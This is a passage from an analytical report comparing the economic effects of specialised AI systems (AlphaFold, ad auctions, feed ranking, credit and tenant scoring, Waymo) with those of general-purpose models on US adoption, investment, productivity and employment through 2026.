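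AI-designed drugs in general are a little further along. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved none as of October 2026. The closest to approval, zasocitinib, is due for a decision in early 2027, though its discoverers used physics simulations as well as machine learning. The Russian news site Moscow 24 reported in September 2026 that Chinese regulators had approved a first medicine developed with AI. "AI-designed" covers many methods, so neither case shows much about AlphaFold.

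Clinical trials limit what better predictions can achieve. By the FDA's rough figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3, so about 6% pass all three. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better in phase 1 but may not keep that advantage. Even if all of these drugs passed phase 1, only about 9% would pass all three phases at the usual phase 2 and 3 rates.

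### Does AlphaFold support the economic claim after all?

Someone who accepts both the attention claim and the economic claim could say that AlphaFold fits them well. It drew headlines and led to a Nobel Prize, but it has not produced an approved medicine, and it brought Google "little direct revenue", according to Scientific American.

Revenue is a bad measure of AlphaFold's impact because DeepMind gave its output away. The lack of medicines is also weak evidence about its impact, and has little to do with how narrow the system is, since a drug proposed by a general-purpose model would face the same years of trials.

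The reply is right about the economy so far, though. The studies measure papers, structures and citations, and none of them shows an effect on output or health. AlphaFold does show that an advance in a specialised system can have effects beyond publicity, because it changed which proteins biologists study and how they do their experiments. The next sign of an effect on output or health would be an increase in drug-binding tests on the newly predicted proteins. If these tests have not increased by about 2030, the effect will seem more likely to be small than delayed.

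### General systems that use specialised tools

Hassabis calls DeepMind's scientific models, such as AlphaFold, "highly specialized". He thinks that problems such as curing poorly understood diseases will also take general systems that can connect different subjects and suggest hypotheses. He expects those systems to use specialised tools. A general model that needed a protein's structure could run AlphaFold, which takes about a minute on one graphics chip for a protein of 384 amino acids.

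In the fertilisation research, AlphaFold predicted a protein structure, while Pauli's team chose the question, formed the hypothesis and ran the experiments. A general system might take over some of the team's work without replacing AlphaFold. Isomorphic Labs already works roughly this way, combining AI agents that reason about biology with specialised models that predict how molecules behave.

In the summer of 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Jumper had already announced a move to Anthropic. Moult wasn't surprised, because the team had largely solved the problem it set itself. Predicting how proteins change shape and bind to other molecules remains difficult, however. The database is still available, and outside groups continue to build on the software.

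If a general system and a specialised tool produce a medicine together, it may be impossible to say how much of its value comes from each. The general system might never have found the drug without accurate protein structures, and those structures might have gone unused without a system to identify which proteins mattered. Crediting the whole gain to the general system because it is the product the drug company pays for would make the economic case for general systems look stronger than it is.

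## Advertising, ranking and driving: specialised systems with large markets

Advertising software is easier to value than AlphaFold's free predictions because advertisers pay each time it works. Google and Meta use specialised systems to choose ads, and the two companies took in $491 billion from advertising in 2025. The economic claim is hardest to reconcile with these systems, the software that scores job applicants, borrowers and tenants, and the software that drives taxis.

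### How the software chooses an ad

When somebody opens a page with space for one ad, the platform has a fraction of a second to choose one. For each candidate ad, a model estimates the chance that the person will click, using data such as the search terms, the time of day and the person's earlier clicks. The platform multiplies that chance by the advertiser's bid, which is the most the advertiser will pay for a click, and shows the ad with the highest result. Under a common pricing rule, the winner pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's result.

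Here is one auction with invented numbers:

| Ad | Bid per click | Predicted chance of a click | Value of 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes | $2.00 | 1.5% | $30 |
| Car insurance | $6.00 | 0.4% | $24 |
| Concert | $1.00 | 2.0% | $20 |

The shoe ad wins even though the insurer bid three times as much. The shoe shop pays $1.60 per click, the bid that would have matched the insurer's expected $24 per 1,000 showings. The platform can expect 15 clicks and $24 from 1,000 showings of the shoe ad. If it had ignored the predicted click rates and sold the space to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, the insurer would have paid $2 for each of four clicks, or $8 in total.

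Better predictions earn the platform more money. Suppose this person has been comparing car insurance, and a better model estimates a 0.6% chance that they will click the insurer's ad. The ad is now worth $36 per 1,000 showings, so it wins, and the insurer pays $5 per click. The platform's expected income per 1,000 showings rises from $24 to $30.

The person's response then becomes training data, recorded as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. If the model predicted a chance p of a click, a standard loss is −log p after a click and −log(1 − p) otherwise. For the shoe ad, the loss is 4.2 after a click but only 0.015 otherwise, so a surprising response changes the weights far more than an expected one. The platform gets no response to ads it didn't show, so it may try out some ads whose appeal is uncertain.

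Social media feeds use similar predictions but replace the bids with values that the company chooses. When Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in 2023, a like was worth 0.5 and a reply 13.5. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would score 0.16, while one with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply would score 0.06. A post that starts arguments can therefore outrank one that more people enjoy, even if nobody at the company wants more arguments.

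These systems also improve as their markets grow. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a recommender predicts a person's tastes much better if it also learns from similar users. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

### Revenue, breadth and productivity

The annual figures below come from Alphabet's annual report, as reproduced by edgar.tools, and from the results Meta (2026) published in January. The latest quarterly figures come from Xinhua for Meta and from *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, for Google.

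| Advertising revenue | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $264.6 billion | $294.7 billion | $82.0 billion |
| Meta | $160.6 billion | $196.2 billion | $63.1 billion |

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was roughly $13 billion, less than a thirtieth of the two companies' advertising revenue. El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their objection to measuring generality by revenue on this difference.

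The objection is sound, but their examples are weaker than they look. For AdSense, which places ads on other companies' websites, they cite Google's total advertising revenue for 2023, $237.9 billion. The line in Alphabet's accounts that includes AdSense was only $31.3 billion that year and fell to $29.8 billion in 2025. For BlackRock's Aladdin, they cite the $21.6 trillion of assets it managed in 2020, which is other people's money, not revenue. The argument works better for Google's advertising systems as a group, which still do only a few closely related tasks.

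Revenue also overstates what the software adds to the economy. Much of the money used to go to newspapers and television, and advertisers pay for access to a search engine's or social network's audience as well as for good predictions. A better measure is how much more advertisers would spend if the predictions were worse. Wernerfelt and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, using an experiment that covered tens of thousands of Meta's advertisers. Without data about what people did on other websites and apps, the typical cost of winning a new customer rose by about a third.

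American companies spent about $259 billion on online advertising in 2024, or 0.9% of GDP. If better predictions cut the cost of all this advertising by a quarter, productivity would rise by about 0.2%. That is close to the low end of the 0.25% to 0.4% that the same kind of calculation gives for general-purpose models up to mid-2026. The comparison is rough. The advertising estimate leaves out whatever the predictions achieve without outside data, which makes it too low. But it also counts some customers who would otherwise have bought from a rival, and winning those customers adds nothing to productivity. Even so, this one specialised use of AI may have raised productivity about as much as general-purpose models had by mid-2026.

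### What experiments show about feed ranking

Researchers have tested how ranking affects people's politics and moods by changing their feeds. The largest experiments took place during the 2020 US election campaign, with Meta's cooperation. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. They randomly gave some of them a feed that showed the newest posts first for three months, while the others kept the usual ranked feed.

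People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook they saw more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil ones. Yet their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party hardly differed from the control group's. In a 2024 comment, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the control group's ranked feed may have contained less misinformation than usual.

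The results on X were different. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from chronological to ranked adopted more conservative positions, for example on the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Those who switched from ranked to chronological did not shift in the opposite direction. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the ranking was removed. This may explain the null result at Meta, where the experiment only removed ranking for people who had used it for years. Neither switch on X significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party.

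More targeted changes to ranking can also change those feelings. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Moving down posts that expressed hostility to the other party made people about 2 points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and moving them up made people about 2 points colder. The effect on each person is small, but a company can apply a ranking change to hundreds of millions of people at once.

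All three experiments probably miss some of ranking's influence, because each changed the feeds of a few users while politicians and publishers kept writing for everyone else's unchanged feeds. They might write different posts if a whole platform changed its ranking.

Ranking may also cause harms other than changes in political attitudes. Meta's results for the third quarter of 2026 included a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with US states over social media and teenagers' mental health. The settlement is poor evidence about the effects of ranking, because the dispute concerned whole products. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) has the same limitation. It reports an experiment that paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being, about 0.09 standard deviations.

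### Scores for job applicants, borrowers and tenants

Automated scoring had large effects even though its predictions were often mediocre. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams thousands of variables on each of more than 4,000 families and asked them to predict six outcomes, including eviction and a parent's job loss. Even the best models predicted poorly and were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

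A modest prediction can be profitable if a company uses it many times. In *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013) studied an American car-finance company that began to score applicants automatically. The company required larger down payments from risky borrowers and lent more to safe ones, and its profit rose by about $1,000 per loan. Some credit scores come from simple statistical formulas that many people wouldn't call AI, but they do the same job as the loan model described at the start of this report.

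People can lose a home or a job because of an error in their score. In Massachusetts, Mary Louis applied for a flat with a voucher that would have covered much of the rent, and the landlord turned her down because of a score from the company SafeRent. Her lawsuit alleged that the score gave too much weight to credit history, ignored the voucher and disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled in 2024 for more than $2 million and agreed to stop scoring most applicants with vouchers.

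Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after being rejected for more than 100 jobs, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by age, among other things. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claims to go ahead as a nationwide collective action. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. That figure doesn't show how many of the rejections the automated tools caused.

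Lawmakers responded to this kind of system years before ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues describe a decade of American rules and proposals about its use in employment, credit, housing and public benefits. The rules could cover such different fields because each system made or supported decisions about people and had a defined task, so an auditor could measure its accuracy and compare results between groups. New York City, for instance, requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias, and Colorado passed a law in 2024 for "high-risk" systems in many fields. The European Union's AI Act also classifies many of these uses as high-risk.

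Scoring seems to have drawn much less public notice than the Go matches. It had no event to broadcast, and a rejected tenant often doesn't know that a score played a part. This comparison is an impression, because the studies of news coverage described earlier did not count scoring separately. If it is correct, it supports the half of the common view that says headlines were a bad guide to importance, but it counts against the other half, because the neglected systems were specialised.

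General-purpose models now do some of this work. Wang and colleagues cite the use of these models in hiring, lending and housing, where they raise the same concerns about fairness. The models are harder to audit because nobody trained them for those specific decisions.

### Driverless taxis and the pay of drivers

Driving is a useful test of the economic claim because it is one skill that employers pay millions of people for. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its service to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*.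 The ten largest fleets total at least 3,600 cars.

The best ride counts come from California's regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo provided 1.53 million rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% from a year earlier. Assuming a full-time driver completes 70 rides a week, Waymo's cars in California do the work of about 5,000 drivers, compared with over 4 million employed drivers in the United States.

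Waymo still loses a great deal of money. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Both figures include other businesses, so Waymo's own revenue was at most $372 million, less than half of one per cent of Google's advertising revenue. The valuation in Hong's title reflects what investors expect Waymo to earn later.

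Even if self-driving technology spread to every vehicle, paid driving would probably fall short of the earlier break-even share of GDP, at which a tool that halves labour costs matches Acemoglu's estimate for all AI. That share was about 2.5%, or about 1.3% if only pay is counted. Wage data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2024 imply that employed drivers of trucks, vans, buses and taxis earned roughly $220 billion, about 2% of all wages and 0.75% of GDP. Adding benefits and self-employed drivers might bring the total to 1% of GDP.

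Halving the labour cost of driving would raise productivity by about 0.5%, a little less than Acemoglu's 0.66%. Cutting it by two-thirds would match his figure. That would be a very large effect for a system with one skill, but it depends far more on trucks than on taxis, because drivers of heavy trucks earn more than half of the $220 billion. Many of them also load and secure goods and deal with customers, which a self-driving system does not do.

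Some costs remain after the driver is removed. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter carried no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times, about 4 times per 100 rides. The rate of remote help per mile did not fall, so empty driving uses staff time as well as electricity.

The calculation leaves out the driving that people do for themselves, which GDP does not count as work. The roughly 240 million licensed drivers in the United States spend about an hour a day at the wheel, or nearly 90 billion hours a year in total. If driverless cars made each hour only $5 more pleasant or useful, the benefit would be worth about $440 billion a year, which is more than all the pay of professional drivers, but hardly any of it would appear in measured productivity.

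### Gradual growth and general-purpose components

A defender of the common view could answer that none of these systems became important through a leap. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, eleven years before Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Google's advertising business also seems to have grown steadily, in both use and prices. Its revenue rose by 11% in 2024 and again in 2025. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that in the third quarter of 2026, clicks on ads in Google's own services rose 8% from a year earlier and the price per click rose 4%.

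The answer is correct about the history, but it only supports the view that sudden leaps in specialised systems seldom change the economy quickly. A specialised system that slowly grows to an enormous size is just as much a counterexample to the economic claim as one that grows overnight. The more useful lesson for forecasters is to look at the size of the market before the size of the advance. A 3% improvement in predicting clicks gets little attention, but on $491 billion of advertising it could be worth about $15 billion a year.

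General-purpose models are becoming part of advertising, ranking and driving systems. Google has used its language model BERT to interpret searches since 2019. Its search page now often includes an answer written by its general-purpose model Gemini, and in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) linked this change to 17% growth in search revenue that quarter. Waymo's researchers have built an experimental driving system, EMMA, on top of Gemini, but in 2024 they described it as too slow and too limited in its use of sensors to drive a taxi by itself.

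However, some of the evidence for this reply shows only that specialised systems use methods from general-purpose AI. Meta trains an advertising model called GEM at a scale similar to that of language models, and reported in 2025 that it had raised the number of purchases and other responses to ads by about 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's feed. GEM uses techniques from general-purpose AI, but it is a specialised system because it only predicts how people will respond to ads and other content.

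Timing also limits how much of the revenue can be due to general-purpose models. Google already earned $224 billion from advertising in 2022, nearly all of it before ChatGPT came out. At most, Gemini and similar models account for the roughly $70 billion of growth between 2022 and 2025, plus any existing revenue that Google would have lost to rival chatbots without them.

The balance may be changing, though. Advertising is still a far larger business for Google than cloud computing, but it no longer adds the most revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $7.8 billion more than a year earlier, while Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells access to AI models, brought in $15.6 billion more. Part of the cloud increase comes from ordinary computing and specialised AI, so it doesn't measure growth in general-purpose AI alone.

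## General-purpose models in the United States economy since 2022

General-purpose AI models have affected the American economy in two ways since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Technology companies have spent enormous sums on the data centres that train and run them, and workers and firms have started to use them. Economic statistics often mix the two effects. Building a data centre adds to GDP straight away, even if nobody finds a good use for its computers, whereas using AI raises GDP only if people produce more or better work with it. Evidence about use matters most for the economic claim, because the effects of a building boom fade when the building stops.

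### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all the company's products in September. In an American survey, about 41% of people reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). But only about 10% of workers use it daily, according to a Chinese news summary of a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo and colleagues (金融界, *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差*, 2026).

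Published estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to nine-tenths. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that the estimates differ because researchers ask different businesses about different things. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the results. Ramp, which runs a platform for company spending, counts its customers that pay for AI. The consultancy McKinsey surveys organisations around the world. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

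| Source | Who it covers | What counts as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Representative sample of US businesses | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6%, early October 2026 |
| Ramp | US businesses on its platform | Paid for an AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | Firm currently uses AI | 69%, November 2025 to January 2026 |
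| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, many at very large organisations | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90%, May to June 2026 |

The Census figure is the best guide to the typical American business, which is tiny. Around the start of 2026, 18% of firms used AI, but the rate was 32% when Census researchers gave more weight to firms with more employees, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). By October, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with 21–24% of firms with fewer than 50, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

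Adoption is also growing quickly. The Census rate rose by about two-fifths in eleven months, from 17.3% in November 2025. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 20–23% of businesses surveyed between December and May expected to use AI within six months. By October the actual rate was already higher. These rates can't be reliably compared with those from earlier years, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services". When it broadened the question in November 2025, the rate jumped from about 10% to about 18% with no matching change in what firms were doing.

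None of these figures covers general-purpose systems alone. The Census question gave machine learning and voice recognition as examples of AI, so a shop with a specialised sales-forecasting program could answer yes. Still, most of the recent growth probably comes from general-purpose models. Yotzov and colleagues found that generating text with language models was the most common use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows that payments for AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's launch, and that Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell general-purpose models, are the providers that most businesses pay.

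AI use within firms is still light. More than two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled what an executive got done in those hours, the executive's total output would rise by less than 4%.

### The effects of building AI

Carollo and colleagues found that companies made plans in 2025 for over $1 trillion of new American data centres, up from nearly $300 billion in 2024. Based on projects announced by May 2026, they expect data-centre investment to reach an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, over 2% of GDP. Morgan Stanley expects the large cloud companies and their newer rivals to spend $946 billion on capital equipment in 2026 and $1.66 trillion in 2027.

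Carollo and colleagues estimate that about half of data-centre spending goes on imports, especially chips and other advanced equipment. Imports don't add to GDP, so $880 billion of investment would directly support only about $440 billion of domestic production. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) found that AI-related investment had contributed meaningfully to growth since the start of 2025, but that imports cancelled much of the contribution in some quarters.

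The boom has also raised prices. Video, audio and computing goods had been getting about 3% cheaper each year, but in the twelve months to March 2026 their prices rose by nearly 8%. Memory chips and storage devices became more expensive as data centres bought them up, and software companies may have been charging customers for new AI features. In *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, Schneider (2026) reports the view of Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, that AI investment is pushing up demand and inflation now, while any productivity gains that might lower prices will come later.

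This investment is already a far larger economic effect than any that could be attributed to AlphaGo or AlphaFold. But companies are building for customers they hope to have. If those customers don't come, the construction will have raised GDP for a few years and left behind expensive buildings. The spending figures also include some investment unrelated to general-purpose models. Soto and colleagues warn that the big technology companies' accounts do not separate AI from other capital spending, and the same companies also need computing power for advertising and ranking.

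Carollo and colleagues report that the firms producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. These firms' revenue is some evidence that the models do useful work, since buyers expect to benefit from them, but a firm can pay for a subscription for a long time before finding out whether it helps.

### Has AI raised productivity?

American productivity growth has picked up in recent years. Carollo and colleagues found that AI has had only a small effect on it so far, and they think the increase mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Their paper came out in November 2026, but they finished most of the analysis in June, so it does not cover how firms used models released later that year.

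Executives report similar results. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, 89% said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. Productivity here meant sales per employee, and executives may not be able to separate AI's effect on sales from other influences. But they would probably have noticed if AI had transformed many of these firms.

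The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year, which would be substantial in an economy where output per worker has grown by 1.22% a year since 2010. These forecasts are better evidence of the executives' plans than of the result, because executives may know their own businesses well but have little experience of reorganising a firm around AI.

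National data on AI's economic effects are hard to interpret, and two economists disagreed about them in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson saw a productivity take-off in revised employment figures, which showed that employers added 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from a first estimate of 584,000. If output kept growing while employment barely did, output per worker must have risen. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in productivity or employment statistics, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms.

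Brynjolfsson correctly calculates the size of the productivity gain, but his arithmetic doesn't show what caused it. One way to look for the cause is to compare industries. If AI is responsible, productivity should grow faster in finance and professional services, where workers can use it a lot, than in construction or hospitality. Soto and colleagues found that productivity does appear to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but the pattern has been fairly stable over time. Because the gap existed before ChatGPT, it is not evidence of ChatGPT's effect.

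The strongest sign of a recent change comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) compares its output per worker with the whole economy's:

| Growth in output per worker | Information sector | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly average, 2010–2026 | 7.68% | 1.22% |
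| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 13.70% | 2.17% |

The sector grew about 6 percentage points faster than its long-run average. It employs only 1.8% of workers but produces a little over 5% of GDP, so that extra growth would add roughly 0.3 percentage points to national growth. This would be about a third of the amount by which national growth exceeded its own average.

Even this may come more from building AI than from using it. The sector includes data centres, which produce a lot of output with very few employees. If a data-centre company doubles its sales of computing power to AI developers, the sector's output per worker rises even if no journalist or programmer gets more done. Separate figures for publishing and data processing would help to show which contributed more. One year is also a short period over which to judge such a volatile measure.

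The statistics may also miss some real gains. In services, statisticians often infer output from revenue. Suppose a law firm uses AI to draft twice as many contracts and halves its price for each. Its revenue stays the same, so unless the price index records the full fall in price, the statistics will understate the growth in its output. Small measured effects therefore don't prove that the real effects are small, though the same problem affected productivity figures long before generative AI.

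### Employment

AI has had little visible effect on total employment. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, in which 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees in the previous six months. Slightly more firms reported an increase (2.3%) than a decrease (2.0%).

About a tenth of the firms using AI said it had taken over tasks that employees used to do. Among these firms, the share reporting that AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. If a fifth of all firms use AI, these figures imply that only about one firm in 700 has handed over a large number of tasks to it.

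Young workers may be an exception. Carollo and colleagues cite research finding that, after language models arrived, employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to older people in the same occupations and to people in less exposed ones. This does not mean that 16% of these young workers lost their jobs. Employers seem to have reduced hiring of beginners more than they dismissed existing staff, so the change barely appears in layoff figures.

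One plausible explanation is that beginners do more of the simple, well-documented tasks that a language model can do, while experienced staff know things about their firm that nobody has written down. If so, the effect could grow as models improve. Firms that stop hiring beginners will also eventually run short of experienced staff.

### Faster tasks and larger output

Experiments on individual tasks often find much larger gains than the national figures show. In randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, Zheyuan Cui and co-authors gave some software developers an early AI coding assistant. Across 4,867 developers, access to the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%, though the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 6% to 46%.

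Developers' impressions are a poor substitute for such trials. In early 2025 the research group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers. With AI they took 19% longer, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The misjudgement still matters because much of the evidence about AI at work consists of people's opinions. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found, in a survey of American executives, that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived.

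A large productivity gain on one task can mean a small gain for the firm. Suppose developers spend 30% of a project writing code. If they complete 26% more of that work per hour, coding takes about 21% less time and the whole project takes about 6% less. Soto and colleagues cite bottlenecks elsewhere in the work as one reason why productivity gains in experiments do not add up to a national increase.

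Anthropic's use of its own models is an extreme case. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the company's code. In an August 2025 survey, 132 of its engineers and researchers reported using Claude in about 60% of their work and said it made them about 50% more productive. These figures are self-reported and come from a company that sells the product, but they are compatible, because engineers do more than write code. If writing code takes a third of an engineer's time and AI reduces that to almost nothing, the engineer can do about 50% more work in the same time, rather than achieve the tenfold gain one might expect from the 90% figure alone.

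Tests of AI on realistic work have also produced very different results depending on how much of a job they include. OpenAI's GDPval gives a model a clear brief for a single piece of professional work, such as a legal document or a nursing plan, and experts compare the result with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional about 48% of the time. A month later, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published the Remote Labor Index, which uses 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as animation and architecture. The best AI agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. Both scores were soon outdated (GPT-5.2 reached about 71% on GDPval that December), but a forecaster relying on either one alone would have badly misjudged how much paid work AI could do in 2025.

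METR's measure of progress, the time horizon, is easier to follow over several years. METR times human experts on software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Soto and colleagues report that this length has been doubling every several months. They note that the time horizon measures what is technically feasible, and that a firm also has to pay for computing and for connecting the model to its systems.

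A model that succeeds only half the time is also too unreliable for most unsupervised work. But as with the three-digit sums, a small gain in accuracy at each step can greatly raise the chance of getting a whole job right. A modest improvement could therefore let a firm stop checking every result, and the savings might come suddenly.

### Reorganisation and the electricity precedent

Electricity is the standard example of a long delay between a technology's arrival and its economic effect. Commercial power stations opened in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the century. Their share reached about half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose rapidly over the next decade.

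Factory owners first used electric motors without changing the layout of their factories. A steam engine had turned one long shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Replacing the steam engine with a big electric motor saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new factories and working practices, and few owners would scrap a working factory to make the change.

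Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam's productivity gains came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first such a small part of the economy. Computers also took time to raise productivity, but less than steam did. Kishtainy expects AI to affect the economy sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did, though perhaps without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict.

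Reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $20 million a year and assigns 5 of them to redesign how it works. Output falls to $19 million, so measured productivity drops by 5%. The firm is gaining something valuable, but statisticians mostly leave the redesign out of investment, although they count the computers the firm buys. If the redesign then lets all 100 employees produce 10% more than they originally did, output grows to $22 million and measured productivity rises by 16%. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

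The J-curve could explain why AI's effects have been small so far, though Slok's comment on whether AI has one was "Maybe. Maybe not." Weak productivity is not a sign that strong productivity is coming, because a useless technology would also produce disappointing figures.

There is also little sign that firms have made the investments the theory requires. In the Census survey, 64% of the businesses using AI had changed nothing about the business to use it. Only 15% had trained existing staff, and 15% had developed new ways of working. Most resemble a factory owner who has replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft. Carollo and colleagues also think firms will need to redesign their organisations and use AI in their main production processes before they see large, lasting gains. They add that firms have used AI relatively little in research and development, where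 it might contribute most to long-run growth.

### How quickly will the effects spread?

Robin Hanson, who took the gradual side in the debate about AlphaGo Zero, expects AI to take decades to have a big economic effect. *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, his post on Overcoming Bias, compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies (GPTs) such as steam, electricity and personal computers. Each required firms to reorganise and to invest in other things that made the technology useful. Hanson also thinks that enthusiasm for automation and stock prices repeatedly rise and fall together, with booms ending around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the present boom to end soon. He would take noticeable changes in GDP growth or in the share of people who work as signs of a much larger effect.

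This argument is weak in that it uses almost no information about AI. Hanson considers that a strength, since details have misled enthusiasts before. But if an earlier technology spread slowly for a particular reason, it matters whether that reason also applies to AI. Electricity spread slowly partly because factories last for decades, whereas a firm can start using a language model the same day. Wells (2026) notes in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that businesses have adopted AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet at comparable stages.

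The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human control. They distinguish between inventing better models, developing useful products, deciding to adopt them, and making the slower changes to organisations and laws that make adoption worthwhile. Models can improve very quickly without speeding up these organisational and legal changes. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, people will also want evidence of safety, which takes time to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many jobs to shift towards supervising AI systems.

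They also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. An early survey found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it so infrequently that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The executives' 1.5 hours a week suggest that the warning still applies to some extent.

Some people expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies because it can do part of the work of adapting a firm to use it. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, read the manuals and draft new procedures. Better models should therefore make reorganisation cheaper, as well as the work itself. Hanson quotes a weaker version of this argument from the business researcher Andrew McAfee, who expects quick effects because generative AI spreads over the internet and responds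 to ordinary language. Hanson replies that firms need much more than that to get value from AI, and that many have found it hard.

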